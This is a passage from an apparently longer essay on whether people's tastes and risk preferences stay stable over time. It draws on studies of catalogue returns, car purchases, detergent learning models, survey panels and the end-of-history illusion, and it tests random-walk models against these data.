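Someone who orders a winter coat from a catalogue has to predict how much she will want it when it arrives, and the company's records show whether she sends it back. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, compared orders for cold-weather items with the temperature on the day of the order. If that day was 30°F colder, the chance of a return was 3.95% higher. This increase is relative, so a return rate of 10% would rise to about 10.4%.

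Even people who forecast perfectly may well buy more coats on cold days, because that is when they notice that their old coat has worn thin. But they should be no more likely to return those coats than coats bought on other days. If a cold day in October were a sign of a cold winter, they would have more use for the coat and should return fewer. Projection bias can explain the extra returns, because people who are cold when they order overestimate how much they will want warm clothes later. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a model of the bias to the orders and estimated α, the weight people wrongly give to their present state, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The Amsterdam office workers' snack choices implied a value of roughly 0.37.

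Returns probably understate the number of mistakes, since some people keep a coat they regret buying because sending it back takes effort. But a cold snap might also bring in customers who seldom order from catalogues and are worse at guessing their size. They would return more coats even if they had judged their tastes correctly.

Recent weather affects which cars people buy, even though a car is a much bigger purchase and lasts for years. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) found this in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, using data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions. When the temperature was 20°F above normal, convertibles' share of sales rose by a little under a tenth. After about ten inches of snow, the share of vehicles with four-wheel drive rose by around 6% over the next few weeks.

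Timing could explain some of this. A person who has already decided on a convertible may wait for a sunny Saturday to collect it, in which case sales should dip afterwards. She might also learn something from a test drive with the roof down that she couldn't learn in the rain, although someone who already owns a convertible would learn little. Or the weather might draw attention to one feature of the car without changing anyone's forecast of how much they will enjoy it.

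*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* gives some support to the idea about attention. Shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy ones, but the weather didn't affect sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather. On hot days, people shopping for air conditioners also searched less and bought less efficient models. Projection bias doesn't easily explain why they chose less efficient models, because someone who overestimates how often she will need cooling should care more about running costs. But an air conditioner bought in a heatwave is useful that night, so buying one in a hurry may not be a mistake.

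Weather is also an easy case for predicting one's own tastes, since everyone knows it will change back. If people misjudge their tastes even then, they may do worse with a change they have never experienced, but purchase records for coats and cars don't show whether they do.

### Learning about detergents

Purchase records can also show how people choose when they don't yet know what they like. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, fitted two learning models to supermarket scanner data on laundry detergent purchases. In both models, a household is unsure how good each brand is and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule after using the brand or seeing an advertisement for it. The household in the myopic model buys the brand with the highest expected utility today, while the one in the forward-looking model also considers what it would learn from trying a brand, as Houlding's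 shopper does when she eats a banana on the first day.

The forward-looking model fitted the purchases better, and the difference was statistically significant. But the two models produced similar estimates of what households cared about and had similar implications for marketers. Both predicted purchases better than formulas in which a household is simply more likely to buy a brand it has bought before. In both models, households were averse to risk in brand quality.

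One reason planning ahead makes so little difference is that each wash teaches a household less about a brand than the one before. Suppose the household's uncertainty about the brand has a variance of 4, and each wash gives an impression whose error also has a variance of 4. After n washes, the remaining variance is 4/(n + 1), so the first wash reduces it from 4 to 2, but the tenth only reduces it from 0.40 to 0.36. A household that has been buying detergent for years therefore has little reason to experiment unless a new brand appears. Purchases of a product that people have never used would be a better test of whether they plan for learning.

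*Learning Models*, a later review, credits Erdem and Keane with making it feasible to estimate models that combine forward-looking buyers, risk aversion and more than one source of information. But a good fit doesn't prove that tastes stay the same. Erdem and Keane's models don't allow for changes in what a household values, so if a household tires of a scent it used to love, the model has to attribute this to unfavorable information about the brand. Habit and stockpiling can also make people buy the same detergent repeatedly.

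Over a long enough period, a household that is learning about a fixed set of brands should change its estimates less and less, while a household whose tastes follow a random walk should keep changing at the same rate. To look for this difference, a researcher needs to ask the same people the same question for many years.

### How closely old answers match new ones

Large surveys have done this for attitudes to risk. Researchers usually report the correlation between people's answers on two dates, which is 1 if the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concluded that individual risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to support the usual assumption that they never change. She proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution whose mean moves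 over the years. Stress, emotion or tiredness can push the person away from that mean on a given day.

The correlation between people's earlier and later answers depends heavily on how researchers ask about risk. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) found in *Risk Preference* that after five years it was only about 0.2 for choices between lotteries, but about 0.5 for questions about how willing people are to take risks. For those questions, it was hardly lower after ten years. The correlation for Big Five personality traits is about 0.6 after ten years.

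Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. They separated lasting differences between people from random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. It is also the correlation we would expect if people answered again immediately, with no memory of their first answer.

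| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour in a task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Much of the apparent instability of lottery choices is therefore noise. Dividing Mata and colleagues' five-year correlations by these reliabilities gives 0.2/0.25 = 0.80 for lotteries and 0.5/0.61 = 0.82 for stated willingness. These figures are rough, but they suggest that what the two methods measure is about equally stable. In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade and found even lower correlations, close to zero,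 between experimental measures of risk aversion.

The more reliable questions are a poor substitute for lotteries because the two measure largely different things. Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between stated willingness to take risks and behaviour in tasks, and correcting for random error raises this only to about 0.15/√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.38. A utility function describes choices between gambles, but the best long-run data are on stated willingness.

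Attitudes also vary over much shorter periods. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people in 2020. Their risk aversion and patience varied from day to day, partly with changes in the number of COVID-19 hospitalizations. Anyone who treated these daily changes as permanent would greatly overestimate how much people change in a year, because the sum of 365 independent daily changes has 365 times the variance of one.

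Discounting looks steadier, at least in the aggregate. Over two years, Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, offered about 1,400 people real choices between earlier and later payments. Overall, the choices and estimated discount rates didn't change. The correlations for individuals were high by the standards of this research, although some people did change. Two years is short for a retirement plan, but the result is encouraging for an analyst who wants to use one discount schedule for a population.

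### Testing the random walk

Suppose a taste has variance S² across people today, and each person's taste then follows a random walk whose yearly steps have variance σ². After t years, the variance across people is S² + tσ². The covariance between the old and new tastes is still S², because the steps are independent of where people started. The correlation is therefore

S²/(S × √(S² + tσ²)) = S/√(S² + tσ²)

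If σ² is a tenth of S², the correlation is 0.71 after 10 years and 0.5 after 30, and it keeps falling towards zero. If people's tastes never change but their answers contain random error, the correlation is below 1 from the first retest and stays at the same level.

Bagaïni and colleagues use a formula that allows for something in between:

correlation after t years = reliability × [1 − c(1 − s^t)]

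Here c is the share of lasting differences between people that can change, and s is the proportion of that share's correlation that remains after each year. If s is below 1, the correlation levels off at reliability × (1 − c). This would happen if everyone tended to return to a personal level.

The differences between these models are easiest to see when the models all agree at one point, so each row below has a correlation of about 0.50 after five years. The first three rows also assume a reliability of 0.61.

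| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Pull towards a common average | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Pull towards a personal level (c = 0.2, s = 0.6) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fixed taste with random error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Mata and colleagues' figures, about 0.5 after both five and ten years, fit the last two rows better than the random walk. But most of their long-run data came from a single German survey, and the gap between 0.43 and 0.49 is not large. Bagaïni and colleagues used data on intervals of up to 20 years and found that the correlations for stated willingness and reported frequency fall substantially as the interval grows. They still estimate a good deal of long-term stability, which counts against a pure random walk, but their formula doesn't include the random walk as a special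 case, so they haven't compared the two directly.

A random walk also implies that people grow steadily less alike. In the first row of the table, the variance of people's answers nearly doubles in ten years. On a scale from 0 to 10, the answers would eventually cluster at both ends. A researcher could use the same surveys to check whether answers spread out this way, which would be a more discriminating test than the correlations.

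*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) tested the random walk more directly, using up to 15 years of data from a Dutch household survey. To measure risk aversion, 2,964 people rated six statements about saving and investing, such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe". In the model, a person's true risk aversion this year is α times last year's, plus the effect of characteristics such as income and age, plus a lasting shock. (This α is unrelated to projection bias.) A random walk requires α to be exactly 1.

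A simple comparison of each year's answers with the previous year's gives an α of about 0.7, but random error in the answers lowers this estimate. Salamanca corrects for the error by using people's answers from two years ago to predict last year's, since the errors in the two years should be unrelated. This raises the estimate for risk aversion to 0.966, with a standard error of 0.010. Random error accounts for about 30% of the variance in the answers, while each year's lasting shocks account for only about 5%.

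So Salamanca rejects the random walk for risk aversion, but the estimate of 0.966 is close to the random walk's value of 1. At that rate, it takes about 20 years to close half of the gap between a person and the average for similar people. If the mean of the shop owner's target also moved back towards 0 by 3.4% a year, her forecast preference would switch from the sure 8 to the gamble between years 5 and 6, instead of between years 4 and 5. A random walk would be a reasonable approximation for a plan of that length if household needs behave like answers about investing, which none of these surveys tested.

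The estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. When Salamanca used only people who answered in every year of a given period, α ranged from 0.90 to 1.07, depending on the length of the period. Another method, which uses half of the six statements to correct for errors in the other half, gave 0.81. Salamanca thinks this figure is too low because a person's mood on the day affects all six answers. For patience, the main estimate was 0.985, which isn't significantly different from 1. However, a stricter version of the test also rejected a value of 1 for patience in most of the periods.

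An α near 1 also doesn't show by itself that a taste is fixed. α is 1 for a taste that never changes, but it is also 1 for a taste that follows a random walk, because today's taste is then the best single prediction of the person's taste at any later date. This is true over twenty years as well as over one, even though the correlation between today's taste and the later one keeps falling. The two cases differ in the size of the lasting shocks, which are zero for the fixed taste. Salamanca reads the estimates as a sign of stability because the shocks are small, and suggests that researchers can treat risk aversion as fixed for a few years. In a simulation based on the Dutch figures, researchers who used a measure of risk aversion more than four years old would reject its true effect on behaviour.

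Income, wealth, age and the other characteristics in the survey predict how risk-averse people are, but they are little help in predicting how their risk aversion will change. Bagaïni and colleagues did find that the speed of change varies with age. Stated willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age, so using one value of σ² for everybody is probably wrong. They found no such pattern for behaviour in tasks, perhaps because that data is so noisy.

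None of these tests refutes Bordley and LiCalzi's moving target. The shop owner's risk aversion at a given profit depends on how far that profit is above the mean of her target, so if the mean follows a random walk, her risk aversion at that profit does too. But a survey question about how willing she is to take risks doesn't specify a profit. She will probably think of gains and losses from wherever she is now, and if her target has moved along with her circumstances, her answer will stay the same. A fair test would be to ask her about the same amounts of total wealth, adjusted for inflation, every few years.

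Correlations also don't measure changes that affect everyone equally. If every respondent became two points less willing to take risks, the correlation would still be 1. Mata and colleagues note that willingness to take risks falls with age on average, so a forecaster should allow for a downward trend as well as random movement around it.

### Expecting no further change

People may underestimate how much their tastes will change. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little in the future.

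In one of the experiments, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now. Quoidbach and colleagues took the difference as a sign that people overpay for the chance to indulge their present tastes later. But part of the difference may arise because people expect ticket prices to rise, or because a band that was at its best ten years ago is not worth $129 to anyone now.

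The main comparison was also between different people. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of 25-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 35-year-olds. The older group may have lived through more change than the younger group will, or may exaggerate how different they used to be. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked the reports against an American panel that had tested the same people about a decade apart, and concluded that bad memory couldn't explain the whole gap between predicted and remembered change. They had no such check for favourite bands and foods.

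Even people who forecast perfectly could produce this pattern. Suppose that over ten years everyone's score for some taste goes up or down by one point with equal probability. The best single prediction is no change, yet ten years later everyone will correctly report that they have changed by a point. Similarly, if each person has a 60% chance of keeping the same favourite food, they should all predict that they will keep it, and 40% of them will be wrong. To find out whether people underestimate change, a researcher would have to ask them for the chance of a change, or for a range of likely scores, and then survey the same people again later.

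Studies that resurvey the same people don't always find that people expect too little change. In 2008, Margie Lachman and colleagues compared Americans' predictions of their own life satisfaction with the ratings they gave about nine years later, and younger adults had expected more improvement than they got. Life satisfaction is not a taste, however, and a person can hope for a better life while expecting to like the same music. The study therefore didn't test whether people can predict what they will count as a good life, which is what a saver or a landowner has to do.
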